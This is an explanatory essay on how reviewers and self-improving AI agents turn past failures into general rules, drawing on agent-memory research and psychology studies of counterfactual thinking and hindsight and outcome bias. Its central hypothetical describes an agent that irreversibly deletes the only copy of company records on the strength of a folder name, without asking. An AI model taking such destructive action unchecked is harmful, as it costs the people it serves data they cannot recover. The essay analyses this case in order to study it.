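# Deriving new behavioural rules for AI agents from counterfactual analysis of past failures

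## What does it mean to derive a rule from a failure?

After a failure, people commonly ask what should have happened instead and turn the answer into a rule for next time. Engineers do this after outages, and courts do something close to it when they settle a dispute and state the principle behind the decision. Developers now use the same method on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by issuing commands to other software. Some agents also review their own failed runs and write down lessons to read before later ones. A rule derived this way has to work on new cases, even though the evidence for it comes from a past one.

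In a hypothetical incident, an administrator tells a company's operations agent to free some space on a server disk that is nearly full. The agent lists the largest folders, finds one named "old-backup" that nobody has changed for over a year, deletes it, and reports that the disk has room again. A month later, the accounts department looks for some records and learns that the folder held the only copy.

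An incident here is a run of a deployed system that ended in harm, or in a failure serious enough for someone to review. The review of this incident is likely to be short, concluding that the agent should have asked first and should do so from now on.

### Three inferences

That conclusion combines three claims. The first, "asking first would have prevented the loss", is a causal claim. It is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if something in the past had been different. It describes a repair, which is a specific change to one past run that would supposedly have turned failure into success. The second, "asking was right, given what the agent knew", is a normative claim about the decision when the agent made it. The third is a general claim about the future situations in which the agent should ask. Only this general claim yields a rule, which is a standing instruction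 of the form "in situations of type S, do A". Any one of the three claims can be false while the other two are true.

Asking the administrator might not have saved the records. The administrator had never opened the folder either, and might have read the name and typed "yes, delete it". Asking would still have been right, because the agent was about to do something irreversible based on a folder name. Asking before such deletions could also be good policy, since on other days the administrator will know what is in the folder. A reviewer who tests a proposed rule only by whether it would have prevented this incident would reject a good rule.

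To test the normative claim, suppose the agent had checked the company's backup catalogue before deleting the folder and found an entry for a second copy. The entry was wrong, and the administrator knew this, so asking would have saved the records. But the agent had good evidence that the deletion was safe, so its decision was reasonable even though it turned out badly. A new rule that the agent should ask before relying on the catalogue may still be justified, because the company now knows that the catalogue contains errors. People who know the outcome have trouble keeping these judgements separate, because they tend to see the outcome as more predictable than it was (hindsight bias) and to judge the decision by its result (outcome bias).

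The general claim can be false in the original example even if the other two claims are true. The company adopts the rule "ask before deleting", but the agent also clears thousands of temporary files every night. The administrator gets thousands of questions, stops reading them, and approves everything, including the deletion of the next folder that holds the only copy of some files.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Checking the causal claim requires finding out what the administrator would have answered. Checking the normative claim requires reading the trajectory, the full record of the agent's observations and actions in the run, only up to the deletion. Neither check reveals much about the general claim, which depends on how many of the other folders the agent will meet hold only copies, how often the agent can tell, and how much of a burden each question is. The legal scholar Frederick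 Schauer and the economist Richard Zeckhauser make this point about regulation in *The Trouble with Cases* (2009). They argue that a policy-maker has to survey the range of behaviour a policy will cover before weighing its benefits and drawbacks. The best speed limit, for example, is not the one that would suit the worst driver or the best driver.

The causal claim is also less definite than it looks, because an incident could usually have been prevented in several ways. The records might have been saved if the agent had moved the folder to another disk or opened it to see what was inside, or if the administrator had listed the folders to leave alone. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes software from IBM Research that extracts written tips from agents' runs. The software distinguishes the immediate cause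 of a failure (what directly triggered it) from the proximate cause (the recent decisions that enabled it) and the root cause (the underlying problem that started the chain). Here the immediate cause is the delete command, and the proximate cause is the decision to trust the folder's name. The root cause may be that the company kept no list of folders holding only copies, and the remedy for that is to make the list, not to give the agent a new rule.

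### Four rules for one incident

Even if everyone settles on "ask first" as the repair, the rule remains open. Here are four candidates.

| Candidate rule | New cases it misses | Right behaviour it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete a folder named "old-backup". | Only copies under any other name | Deleting an "old-backup" folder whose contents exist elsewhere |
| Ask before deleting any folder with "backup" in its name. | Only copies in "archive-2019" or "misc" | Routine removal of backups that newer ones have replaced |
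| Ask before deleting data unless you have confirmed that another copy exists. | Deletions that do harm for another reason, such as removing a folder that a running program needs | Deleting scratch files that have no copy and no value |
| Never delete anything without approval. | Few, provided that people read what they approve | All routine clean-up |

An agent that followed any of these rules would not have deleted the folder on its own initiative, so the incident gives no reason to prefer one rule over another. The rules differ in scope, the set of situations in which each applies. A rule is too narrow if it misses new cases that it should cover, and too broad if it also changes behaviour that was right. The rule about names containing "backup" is both too narrow and too broad.

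In statistics, an overfitted model captures the quirks of its sample along with the pattern. Similarly, a rule is overfitted when accidental features of the incident shape it, so that it fails on new cases. The name "old-backup" misled the agent, but deleting the folder did harm because it was the only copy. A rule based on that name would miss an only copy stored under a different name. Requiring approval for every deletion is a less obvious case of overfitting, because it treats one ruinous deletion as typical when most deletions are harmless.

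The rule about confirming another copy looks the best of the four because it identifies the feature that made this deletion harmful. But the agent needs some way to confirm that a copy exists, and somebody has to write an exception for scratch files without guidance from the incident. The wording of the approval rule is also a problem, because the administrator had told the agent to free space, and an agent could take that instruction as the approval.

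Courts meet the same difficulty whenever they announce a rule in deciding a case. Schauer and Zeckhauser describe a court that rules against a restaurant franchisor for making its franchisees buy napkins and cleaning products from it. The court's rule might cover such tied sales of non-food products in the food industry, all tied sales in that industry, all tied sales in a certain kind of market, or all tied sales. The napkin dispute fits every one of these. Schauer had taken up the problem three years earlier in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, which begins with the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes praising the common law because it "decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards". Schauer replies that deciding a dispute and making a rule are different tasks, and that a vivid case can make the rule worse if it is unlike most of the cases the rule will govern. Even giving a reason is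 a step towards a rule, because a reason is always more general than the decision it supports. A reviewer who writes "the records were lost because the agent did not ask" has begun to generalise, perhaps without noticing.

A broad rule may still be justified. Schauer and Zeckhauser accept that deliberately over-regulating the average case is sometimes the best way to control rare events with grave consequences. A company that must not lose any records might knowingly accept many needless questions. But it would be wrong to adopt the rule in the belief that most deletions are like this one.

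### Places to keep a rule

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. To make an agent, developers add software that runs the model in a loop. The software gives the model its instructions, the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes an action, such as a command to list a folder. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the task ends. Most models retain nothing from one run to the next, so an agent that deleted the wrong folder yesterday has no record of it today unless someone supplies one.

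*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on agent memory, formally describes an agent's next action as depending on the observations and actions so far, the underlying model, a memory and a set of available actions. The last three are a convenient guide to where a rule can go.

Developers can write the rule into the agent's standing instructions, which the model reads at the start of every run. They can also let the agent keep a playbook, a list of lessons that it writes from past runs and reads in later ones. Both are plain text that the model receives alongside the task. Developers can also train the model further on examples in which an agent asks before deleting the only copy of something. This changes the model's numerical weights but doesn't store the rule as a readable sentence. Or they can use a program that intercepts each delete command and blocks it until the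 program finds a second copy or a person approves.

Most research on agents that write their own rules keeps the rules as text. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives practical reasons for this: people can read the text, several models can share it, and experts can remove wrong entries. Some systems also train the model. The system in *Ask Only When Needed* (Cai, Li et al., 2026) stores written lessons from successes, failures and side-by-side comparisons in separate collections, and updates the model's weights from the same stream of tasks.

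### How agents write their own rules

The usual procedure has four steps. The agent runs a task, reflects on the run, stores a lesson, and reuses the lesson later.

One origin of this loop is *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a method for agents that get several tries at one task. After a failed try, a language model reads the trajectory and works out which action led to the later mistakes. It then states which action the agent should have taken and what would have followed. The agent keeps these reflections, usually no more than three, and tries again. In the terms above, each reflection contains a counterfactual and a repair. The general inference isn't needed because the next try is at the same task, where even "the spatula is in the second drawer" is a useful lesson. The retry is also a rough test of the repair, which the disk-space agent can't run because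 it gets no second try at the same folder.

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) carries lessons across tasks. Its agent gathers successful and failed runs on a set of training tasks, and a language model then compares a failure with a success on the same task. The model may add a rule to a running list, edit one, or vote one up or down. Each new rule starts with a score of two, gains a point when the model edits it or votes it up, loses one when the model votes it down, and is removed when its score reaches zero. The agent reads the whole list before every new task, so the step from a particular failure to a general rule matters a great deal. The prompt pushes the model strongly towards generality. It forbids any mention of the particular runs, on the ground that all rules should be "GENERALLY APPLICABLE". This guards against narrow rules such as "never delete old-backup" and, if anything,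 encourages broad ones such as "never delete anything without approval".

Current systems make each step more elaborate, and their developers report that this raises benchmark scores. In ReasoningBank, a language model judges whether a run succeeded and extracts up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and more detailed content. Before a new task, the agent retrieves stored lessons from similar tasks and adds them to its instructions. In ACE, by Zhang and colleagues, a Generator attempts the task, a Reflector diagnoses the attempt, and a Curator adds new entries to the playbook. Each entry includes counts of how often it has helped or harmed.

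The loop depends on something recognising the failure. Shinn and colleagues used, among other signals, a simple heuristic that prompted reflection when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. ReasoningBank relies on the judge model, with no correct answer to check against. Neither method would obviously have caught the disk-space incident. The command worked, the disk had room, and a judge reading the trajectory that evening would probably have recorded a success. Because ReasoningBank also extracts strategies from successful runs, it might then have stored a lesson to look for large old backups first.

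ACE's reflection prompts come close to covering the three inferences. The Reflector has to state why the error occurred, what the model should have done instead, and what principle to remember. The prompts don't include a question about what the agent could have known at the time, and the Reflector is often given the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues partly allow for this by warning the Curator that whoever uses the playbook won't have the correct answers.

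A worked example in the Reflector's prompt shows that a rule can omit an important part of the correction it is based on. An agent counting playlists fetched a fixed ten pages of results and found 10 playlists when there were 23. The correction is to keep fetching until a page comes back empty, then stop. The rule is to "always use while True loop", a loop that runs until something ends it, but it leaves out the stopping condition. According to the example, the agent had chosen a fixed limit to avoid looping for ever, and the rule has no such safeguard.

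A lesson's scope also depends on how the system stores and retrieves it. Fang and colleagues' system can store two lessons from one failure. After an online purchase fails because there is no payment method, it writes a specific tip about checking payment before checkout and a generic one about verifying all prerequisites before any operation that has them. Each entry also records the condition that should trigger it and the run it came from. But the condition helps only if the system retrieves the lesson when the agent needs it. A search by task description could retrieve a lesson about deleting folders for "free disk space" but miss it for "move the mail server", even if moving the server involves deleting a folder at the twelfth step. Cai and colleagues address this by letting the agent retrieve lessons in the middle of a run and training it to judge when to do so.

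In *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) screen for overfitted rules more thoroughly than most. Their system stores the condition for using a lesson separately from its content, and the model must apply a "reshuffle test" to the lesson before writing either. In a simulated household, the model checks whether the rule would still be correct and helpful if every object were somewhere else. "Potato 1 is on countertop 1" fails, but the lesson that the agent can cool food with the fridge without first opening it passes. If every folder in the disk-space incident were renamed, the test would reject the rule about "old-backup" and probably the one about names containing "backup". It would accept "never delete anything without approval", because that rule is equally correct and equally inconvenient whatever the folders are called.

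## How do people turn "if only" into a rule, and does the rule help them?

Since the early 1980s, psychologists have run experiments on how people draw rules from their own failures. Most of the experiments cover one of two steps. In the first, a person thinks of some way a bad outcome could have gone better. In the second, that thought may change what the person does later. The first step limits the second, because people can't make a rule about an alternative they never thought of.

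### Which alternatives come to mind

Changing any one of dozens of things would have prevented a typical accident, but people's "if only" thoughts focus on very few of them. *A Review of Functions of Speculative Thinking* (Huang, Xie and Chen, 2021) describes an early study in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had people read about a driver who has an accident on the way home, either on the usual route or on an unusual one. Participants thought the driver on the unusual route would be more likely to dwell on how things could have gone differently, even though a different route would have avoided the accident in both versions.

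Kahneman and Dale Miller offered an explanation in 1986, called norm theory. They argued that people judge an event against alternatives that it brings to mind from memory and imagination, as well as against expectations they formed beforehand. The event seems abnormal if people easily think of alternatives that differ from it. An unusual route immediately makes people think of the usual one, while the usual route brings nothing in particular to mind. Psychologists call a feature "mutable" if people can easily imagine it being different. *The Efficacy of Downward Counterfactual Thinking for Regulating Emotional Memories*, a paper on anxiety, lists related findings, including that people are more likely to mentally undo an action than a failure to act, and a recent event than a distant one.

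People find it especially easy to imagine human actions having been different. Vittorio Girotto, Paolo Legrenzi and Antonio Rizzo found in 1991 that when a person's action and a non-human factor played the same causal role in an outcome, people preferred to undo the action in their imagination. They gave the example of a driver who has learned to compensate for an old car's faults, for instance by signalling by hand. After a crash, people scrutinise this driver more than they would the driver of a new car, although the old car is what needs inspecting.

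Morris, Moore and Sim (1999), in *Choosing remedies after accidents*, argue that people have this preference because it is easier to imagine a person acting differently than to imagine a different machine in the room. They add that this has no bearing on which is easier to change in reality. A reviewer of the disk-space incident may well have the same preference, because it is easy to picture the agent asking first, whereas the reviewer would have to invent a list of folders that hold only copies.

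### From the thought to the remedy

Morris and colleagues then tested whether the first "if only" determines the remedy. In their story, a factory has started making a new lawn mower on an old assembly line, and the mowers now reach the workers at uneven intervals. Some long-serving workers have begun reaching up the line to start on a mower early, and the foreman has warned them about it. One day a worker, Paul, reaches too far, loses his balance and knocks a mower onto some delicate instruments, which stops production for over three hours.

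The researchers wrote the story so that the line would be the better thing to fix, and they checked this in a pilot study where 54 undergraduates rated two plans on several criteria. One plan changed the workers, by retraining or replacing them, and the other changed the work environment. On average, the students rated the worker plan 3.31 out of 7 for effectiveness and the environment plan 5.51, and they thought the worker plan was more likely to backfire.

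In the main experiments, participants had an "if only" thought before they considered remedies, except for one comparison group.

| Study | What participants did | Share favouring the worker-focused remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 54 undergraduates | Rated both remedies in detail | 13% |
| Experiment 1A, 58 management students | Completed "If only ..." with something about the worker | 56% |
| | Completed it with something about the assembly line | 13% |
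| Experiment 1B, 93 museum visitors | Picked the "if only" about the worker | 49% |
| | Picked the "if only" about the line | 21% |
| Experiment 2A, 62 undergraduates | Had to complete "If only the worker ..." | 24% |
| | Had no "if only" task | 12% |
| | Had to complete "If only the assembly line ..." | 9% |

When students in Experiment 1A were free to choose what to write about, 47% wrote about the worker and 40% about the line. What they wrote was strongly linked to the remedy they recommended, but this could be because a student who already blamed Paul would both finish the sentence with Paul and recommend retraining.

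Experiment 2A dealt with this by assigning the thought at random. On average, all three groups preferred redesigning the line. On a seven-point scale, the margin was 0.29 points after writing about the worker, 1.04 with no prompt and 1.84 after writing about the line. Experiment 2B reversed the order, so its 73 students first wrote about a remedy, or had no such task, and then rated how closely each "if only" matched their own thinking. The remedy they had written about made no detectable difference to these ratings. So the thought seems to shape the remedy, and there was no sign of influence the other way.

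The effect is modest. In Experiment 2A, the two prompted groups differed reliably from each other, but neither differed reliably from the group with no prompt. So the experiment doesn't show that an "if only" about the worker leads to worse choices than no "if only" at all. With about twenty people in each group, the gap between 24% and 12% is only two or three people.

The findings also all come from one invented accident. Experiment 1B repeated the result of 1A with different people and a different format, but it used the same story. Morris and colleagues concede that there is no definitive way to call a remedy better or worse for a hypothetical accident. Their evidence that redesign is better is the opinion of the students in the pilot, and they did not test whether redesigning a real assembly line reduces accidents.

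Still, the format of the question is a concern because "if only" invites people to change one thing, so they may never consider how several causes combined. It also keeps their attention on the one occasion when things went wrong. Morris and colleagues contrast this with an approach that compares an accident with other occasions, including those without accidents. They note that the first diagnosis of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant came from a close reconstruction of events, and that it changed once analysts looked at the organisation's history of related incidents.

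Petrocelli (2013), in *Pitfalls of counterfactual thinking in medical practice*, cites work by David Mandel and Darrin Lehman in which people asked to list counterfactuals named things that might have prevented the outcome, while people asked to list causes named things that vary along with such outcomes. A colleague's hand on Paul's shoulder would have prevented this accident, but reducing accidents across a factory requires knowing what they have in common.

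### Evidence that the thoughts help

Kai Epstude and Neal Roese argued in 2008 that "if only" thoughts usually improve behaviour. Their functional theory holds that people have these thoughts after failing at a goal and that the thoughts prepare them for the next attempt. If so, a bad choice of remedy in one story wouldn't matter much.

The theory describes two pathways. In the content-specific pathway, people turn the thought into a plan. Someone who gets wet and thinks "I'd have stayed dry if I had remembered my umbrella" intends to bring one next time, and later does. In the content-neutral pathway, the thought feels bad, and the bad feeling makes the person try harder or think more broadly, whatever the thought was about. Only the content-specific pathway involves anything like a rule. If people improve because they are trying harder, that isn't evidence that they drew the right lesson.

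Roese published the best-known supporting experiments in 1994. In one, people recalled a disappointing exam and imagined how it could have gone better (an upward counterfactual) or worse (a downward one). Those who imagined a better result reported stronger intentions to do things that would help them succeed. In another, people solved anagrams on a computer, thought about their performance, and then tried more anagrams. They improved more after upward thoughts than downward ones, and more after additive thoughts ("if only I had also done this") than subtractive ones ("if only I hadn't done that").

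A later anagram experiment suggests that effort accounts for some of this. *Counterfactual thinking, persistence, and performance* (Markman, McMullen and Elizaga, 2008) distinguishes between dwelling on the better outcome of an upward counterfactual as if it were real (reflection) and comparing what really happened with it (evaluation). Participants who evaluated increased their persistence more on a second set of anagrams and did better on it. The content-neutral pathway would predict the longer persistence.

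The evidence closest to incident review comes from aviation. Michael Morris and Paul Moore, two of the three researchers behind the lawn-mower experiments, studied how pilots respond to near accidents. They analysed reports that experienced pilots had filed after dangerous incidents, and put college students in a flight simulator. As Morris and colleagues summarise the early results, pilots often thought about how the incident could have gone worse and how it could have gone better, but only the thoughts about better outcomes helped them learn. The thoughts that helped were about the pilot's own actions.

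In the full study, published in 2000, accountability to superiors in the organisation reduced this learning. Morris and Moore attribute this to people being less willing to entertain complex, self-critical thoughts when they must answer to a superior. This is a problem for the after-event reviews that many organisations hold, because superiors often attend them. The simulator experiment supports the view that accountability caused the reduction, because Morris and Moore assigned the accountability conditions at random. The written reports are weaker evidence of learning, because pilots may not have followed their recorded lessons on later flights.

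These results seem to conflict with the lawn-mower story, where thinking about a person's action led to the worse remedy, but the pilots were thinking about their own actions, which they could change on the next flight. The participants in the factory experiments were thinking about someone else's actions, and the uneven line would still have tempted Paul's colleagues whatever the manager told them.

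Hammell and Chan (2016), in *Improving Physical Task Performance with Counterfactual and Prefactual Thinking*, compared counterfactual thinking about the past with prefactual thinking, which is about what will happen if someone does something next time. In the first of two experiments, 42 students played three rounds of an archery game on a Nintendo Wii. Between rounds, a third of them spent two and a half minutes completing "My score in the game would have been better if ...", another third wrote about what would make their score better next time, and the rest drew pictures. The second experiment followed the same plan with 42 people balancing on a wobble board.

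Both thinking groups improved from each round to the next in both experiments. The people who drew pictures ended the archery game with no reliable gain over their first round, and they didn't improve on the wobble board. Looking forward made people focus more on what they could control. In the wobble-board experiment, the prefactual group wrote an average of 6.7 thoughts about things they could control and 0.2 about things they couldn't, compared with 4.0 and 1.8 in the counterfactual group, but the prefactual group performed no better.

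The comparison with drawing makes both kinds of thought look more effective than they may be. Hammell and Chan chose the drawing task partly to keep people from thinking about the game, so any reflection on the game might have worked as well as an "if only". Each group had only 14 people. In practice on the wobble board, the drawing group averaged 5.3 seconds, against 10.0 and 9.3 for the other two groups, although Hammell and Chan found no systematic difference at that stage. Participants also repeated the same task within half an hour, so even a very narrow rule would have helped them.

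### Evidence that the thoughts mislead

The clearest case against "if only" comes from the Monty Hall problem, a game in which the thought is always true because a player who loses would have won with the other choice. The player picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens a different door with a goat behind it and offers a switch to the remaining door. Switching loses if the first pick was right, which happens one time in three. Otherwise the host has to leave the prize door closed, so switching wins. Over 60 games, a player who always switches can expect about 40 wins, and a player who always stays about 20.

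After each of the 20 games that the switching player loses, the player can truthfully say, "If only I had stayed with my first door, I would have won." Yet switching was the right decision, and the rule "stay with your first door" would halve the player's chance of winning. A reviewer could therefore verify with complete certainty that the repair would have won the game and still adopt a bad rule, because the general claim does not follow from the causal one.

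In principle, "if only" thoughts could also push people towards switching, since losses from staying are just as easy to put right in imagination and a player who often stays will have many of them. Petrocelli and Harris (2011), in *Learning Inhibition in the Monty Hall Problem*, had people play 60 games and list their thoughts. Petrocelli reports that, on average, people switched in no more than about 38% of games in any block of ten. They thought "if only" more often after switching and losing than after staying and losing, and they overestimated how often switching had lost. This fits the older finding that actions are easier to undo in imagination than inactions, since switching feels like doing something.

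Listing thoughts doesn't show that they cause the failure, so in a second study Petrocelli and Harris gave half the participants counterfactual statements. Switching peaked at about 40% in that group and about 55% in the other, which is evidence of a causal effect. But the supplied thoughts account for only part of the failure, because even 55% is far below the ideal of always switching.

Other researchers have found the same slow learning without asking about "if only" thoughts. Donald Granberg and Thad Brown had people play 50 games, and by the last ten the players switched about half the time. When a win by switching earned four times as many points as a win by staying, the figure rose to 85%. Petrocelli later had ten practising physicians play 60 games, and by the end they too switched about half the time. That study had no comparison group and didn't record the physicians' thoughts,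 so it shows that doctors also learn the game slowly but provides little evidence about why.

Petrocelli also describes an experiment with two stocks, in which the better choice alternated from one year to the next. Most participants hadn't noticed this after 30 rounds, and the more often participants responded to a round with an "if only" thought, the less likely they were to learn the pattern. One proposed reason is that people remember the outcome they imagined instead of the one they got, which disrupts the pattern in memory. *The Sin of Prediction* reports five experiments on this idea using a biased coin.

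Exams are a fairer test of the functional theory, because students can act on what they learn. In *If only I could stop generating counterfactual thoughts*, Petrocelli, Seta and colleagues (2012) gave 57 students a 16-question practice exam in English, mathematics, reading and science. The students saw the correct answers with explanations, studied for as long as they liked, with a five-minute minimum, and then took a second exam with different questions. After each wrong answer, half had to write how they might have got it right, while the others wrote whatever came to mind.

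The students who wrote counterfactuals studied for an average of 136 seconds beyond the minimum, compared with 183 seconds for the others. Only the comparison group improved reliably on the second exam. An earlier study of 41 students found the same pattern for counterfactuals that arose unprompted. Students improved in the subjects where they hadn't had such thoughts and showed no change in the others.

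Petrocelli and colleagues think the counterfactual thoughts gave students a false sense of competence. One student wrote "Shoulda read the question more carefully" after a wrong answer. That may have been true of that question, but a student who mistakes a lack of knowledge for carelessness sees no reason to study. The students were asked to write how they might have answered correctly, and it is easier to write a fix for one question than to explain what one doesn't know. Developers give similar instructions to agents that reflect on their failures.

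Imagining how things could have gone differently can also keep a habit going. The study *For Better and For Worse* found that frequent gamblers imagined both better and worse outcomes and used the two together to justify continuing to gamble.

### Explanations that are too broad

Asking why something happened creates another problem, because it pushes people towards general answers. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), tested this with 240 people who had to learn which of ten imaginary vehicles were "Daxes" and which were "Kezzes".

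Each vehicle had its own colour, so a participant could memorise ten colours. The categories also followed a pattern, with Daxes suited to cold climates and Kezzes to hot ones. For half the participants the pattern always held. For the other half it failed for two vehicles in every ten, and the exceptions changed from round to round. After each answer, some participants had to explain why the vehicle might belong to its category, while others said aloud whatever they were thinking.

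Explaining hurt learning when the pattern had exceptions. Of the people who explained, 52% never classified all ten vehicles correctly within the 15 rounds allowed, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When the pattern had no exceptions, the explainers were slightly faster, though not reliably. In both conditions, they learned the climate features better and the colours worse.

In a second experiment, 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality each predicted the answer, either perfectly or with two exceptions. Explaining made no difference when the patterns were perfect and increased errors when they weren't. The extra errors were concentrated on the exceptions and persisted into the fifth and last round, after participants had seen the right answer for each individual four times.

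Williams and colleagues set up the conditions to produce this harm, and they accept that ignoring exceptions can be useful when observations are noisy. Williams and Lombrozo's earlier paper, *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, starts from research in which people who explain learn better and apply what they learn more readily to new situations. It attributes these benefits to the same search for unifying patterns. A 2011 conference paper, *Explaining drives the discovery of real and illusory patterns*, also reports harm from explaining, but it is a preliminary version of the 2013 work, so it can't count as a replication.

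These participants generalised without being told to, from a prompt about one vehicle or one person. This is worrying for rules about behaviour because, if models respond to "why" as people do, they already tend to generalise, and ExpeL's requirement for general rules adds to that tendency.

### When the thoughts help and when they don't

Roese and Epstude (2017) took up this criticism of their own functional theory, listing among its challenges the possibility that counterfactuals have mainly harmful effects on behaviour. According to Huang and colleagues, the revised theory holds that a counterfactual helps only if it identifies what really led to the outcome and the person can apply it later. A student pilot who thinks "I'd have landed better if I had lowered my flaps" meets both conditions, while one who blames the volume of the music does not.

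These conditions are too weak. A Monty Hall player who switches and loses can identify exactly what led to the loss and can stay with the first door in every later game, but has no reason to think that staying usually wins.

This suggests that the two sets of results differ most clearly in how much a person can learn about a decision from a single outcome. On a wobble board, a fall usually means the person did something wrong. In Monty Hall, the best strategy loses a third of the time, so a single loss gives almost no information about which strategy to use. The disk-space agent's case is somewhere in between, because deleting an old folder is usually harmless but occasionally ruinous.

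Whether the rule helps also depends on whether the easiest thing to imagine differently is the thing that needs to change. That is true for a pilot who forgot the flaps but not for the manager of the lawn-mower factory. A lesson that fits most cases will still fail on the exceptions. In the exam studies, a plausible fix could also leave people feeling that they had already learned what they needed.

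Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of comparison group. "If only" thoughts looked helpful when Hammell and Chan compared them with drawing pictures, but harmful when Petrocelli and colleagues compared them with free reflection on the same wrong answers. Reflection in general may help, and "if only" thinking may be a poor form of it. Only Williams and colleagues varied the reliability of the pattern within a single experiment, so the other contrasts here depend on comparing studies that differ in many ways.

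Hardly any of these studies tested a rule on a new kind of case. Morris and colleagues looked only at which remedy people chose. The archers, the balancers and the Monty Hall players repeated the task they had just done, and Roese's participants moved from anagrams to more anagrams. The exam studies used a slightly different task, with new questions in the same four subjects, and the "if only" thoughts didn't help there. None of the studies tested a change of task as large as the one facing an agent that deletes the wrong folder and then has to decide whether to ask before moving a mail server.

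*Epiphany Learning for Bayesian Updating* (Chen and Wang, 2010) provides a rare test of whether people apply a learned rule to a changed case. Participants first played Monty Hall with 100 doors. If the host opens all but two of them, staying wins only one time in a hundred, so the advantage of switching is hard to miss. When the participants then played with three doors, they switched more than 80% of the time on average. Most earlier experiments had found lower rates unless players could talk to each other or compete. The players had carried the rule over from a game where staying almost always loses to one where it often wins.

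## How does knowing the outcome distort the lesson?

A Monty Hall player who switches and loses can still work out that switching was right, because the game has fixed odds. The reviewer of a real incident has to estimate how the odds looked before the decision, while already knowing the outcome. That knowledge can cause two errors. Hindsight bias makes the bad outcome seem more predictable than it was. Outcome bias makes the decision seem worse than it was, even when the reviewer estimates the odds correctly.

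### The first experiments

Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, reported the founding experiments on hindsight bias. In one, students read about an unfamiliar conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, then gave probabilities for four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. According to the essay *Hindsight bias*, one group didn't learn how the conflict ended. The other four groups each heard that a different outcome had happened, and had to say what they would have predicted.

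Students rated whichever outcome they had been told about as more likely, even though three of the four groups had been told about something that never happened. The students also changed their view of which details in the account mattered. In two further experiments, people overestimated how much they would have known without being told the outcome, and how much others had known without it. They were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had affected them.

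Knowing the outcome changes which details seem to matter. This is especially harmful to rules, because a rule must describe the situations it covers, and a reviewer builds that description from facts that look like warnings. In the disk-space incident, the folder had gone unchanged for over a year. That looked like a reason to delete it at the time, but after the loss it may look like a sign that the folder was an archive.

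Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published the classic experiments on outcome bias in 1988. In one case, a physician decides to perform a heart bypass on a 55-year-old man, although 8% of patients die from the operation. The operation succeeds in one version and the man dies in the other. Students rated the decision more favourably when he lived. The physician knew the same things in both versions, and the students were told the risk, so they didn't need to infer it from the result.

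A reviewer shows hindsight bias if they say anyone could have foreseen the loss of the records. They show outcome bias if they accept that the loss was a one-in-a-thousand accident but still call the agent careless because it happened.

Some revision after an outcome is correct, though. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws two red and two blue balls, replacing each one, and then draws another blue. Before the fifth draw, the probability of blue was 50%. Afterwards it should be higher, and it is 57% if every mix was equally likely at the start. A reviewer should use the 50% figure to judge a prediction about the fifth draw, but the 57% figure to predict the sixth. Similarly, a reviewer should judge an agent's decision by the odds before the outcome, but write the new rule using the updated odds. Hindsight bias leads reviewers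 to judge the old decision by the updated odds, or worse ones.

### How large the biases are, and what reduces them

Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found the bias again. They also repeated, with 608 people, a later experiment on predictions. The average effect in that replication was d = 0.40, according to the entry *On the psychology of experimental surprises* in FORRT's catalogue of replications. The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers, so at 0.40 the two sets of answers overlap heavily. But FORRT's entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists two failed replications of Fischhoff's 1975 paper alongside the successful one. Seda and colleagues, who ran one of the failed replications in 2025, concluded that the original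 experiment has low replicability.

*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) summarises an experiment by Kneer and Skoczeń that measured both biases in one story about a person who takes a risk. Participants first estimated the chance of harm. One group then learned that harm had followed, and the other learned that it hadn't. The two groups' first estimates were similar, but afterwards those who had read about harm rated it as more probable and judged the person more negligent, more blameworthy and more deserving of punishment. These differences were all larger than d = 0.46, and the largest was 0.83. Making an estimate beforehand therefore didn't remove either bias.

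Professional experience may not remove outcome bias. *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study by Ana Martins and colleagues of 60 pilots qualified to fly on instruments. The pilots read four scenarios with either a good or a bad ending. In one, a crew continues an approach although the weather radar shows heavy rain, and either lands safely or has to escape a downdraft. The pilots rated the quality of the decision, its risk, and how likely they were to do the same. All three ratings were more favourable after good endings, whether pilots had more or fewer than 2,000 hours in command. However, the scenarios came from an online survey, and the risk rating is ambiguous evidence of bias because a pilot might reasonably learn something about radar returns from a downdraft.

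The evidence on remedies is mixed. Andrew Gilbey, who studied outcome bias and two other biases in pilots with Stephen Walmsley, told The Independent that explaining the biases to people had almost no effect (*Pilots 'very likely' to misjudge flying conditions due to irrational decisions*). Asking people to return to their earlier point of view worked better in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*. People who had judged an outcome in hindsight gave it an average probability of 58.85%, which fell to 49.22% when the researchers then asked them to judge it as if in foresight. That drop was about as large as the usual hindsight bias.

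Seeing both possible endings also reduces the distortion. In another of Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments, each participant read the versions with and without harm before answering. Ratings of probability and negligence then differed little between the two versions (d no higher than 0.26), though differences in blame and punishment remained larger. A reviewer could use this method by writing out the same run with a harmless ending and asking whether the agent's decision still looks like a mistake.

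### Two kinds of wrong rule

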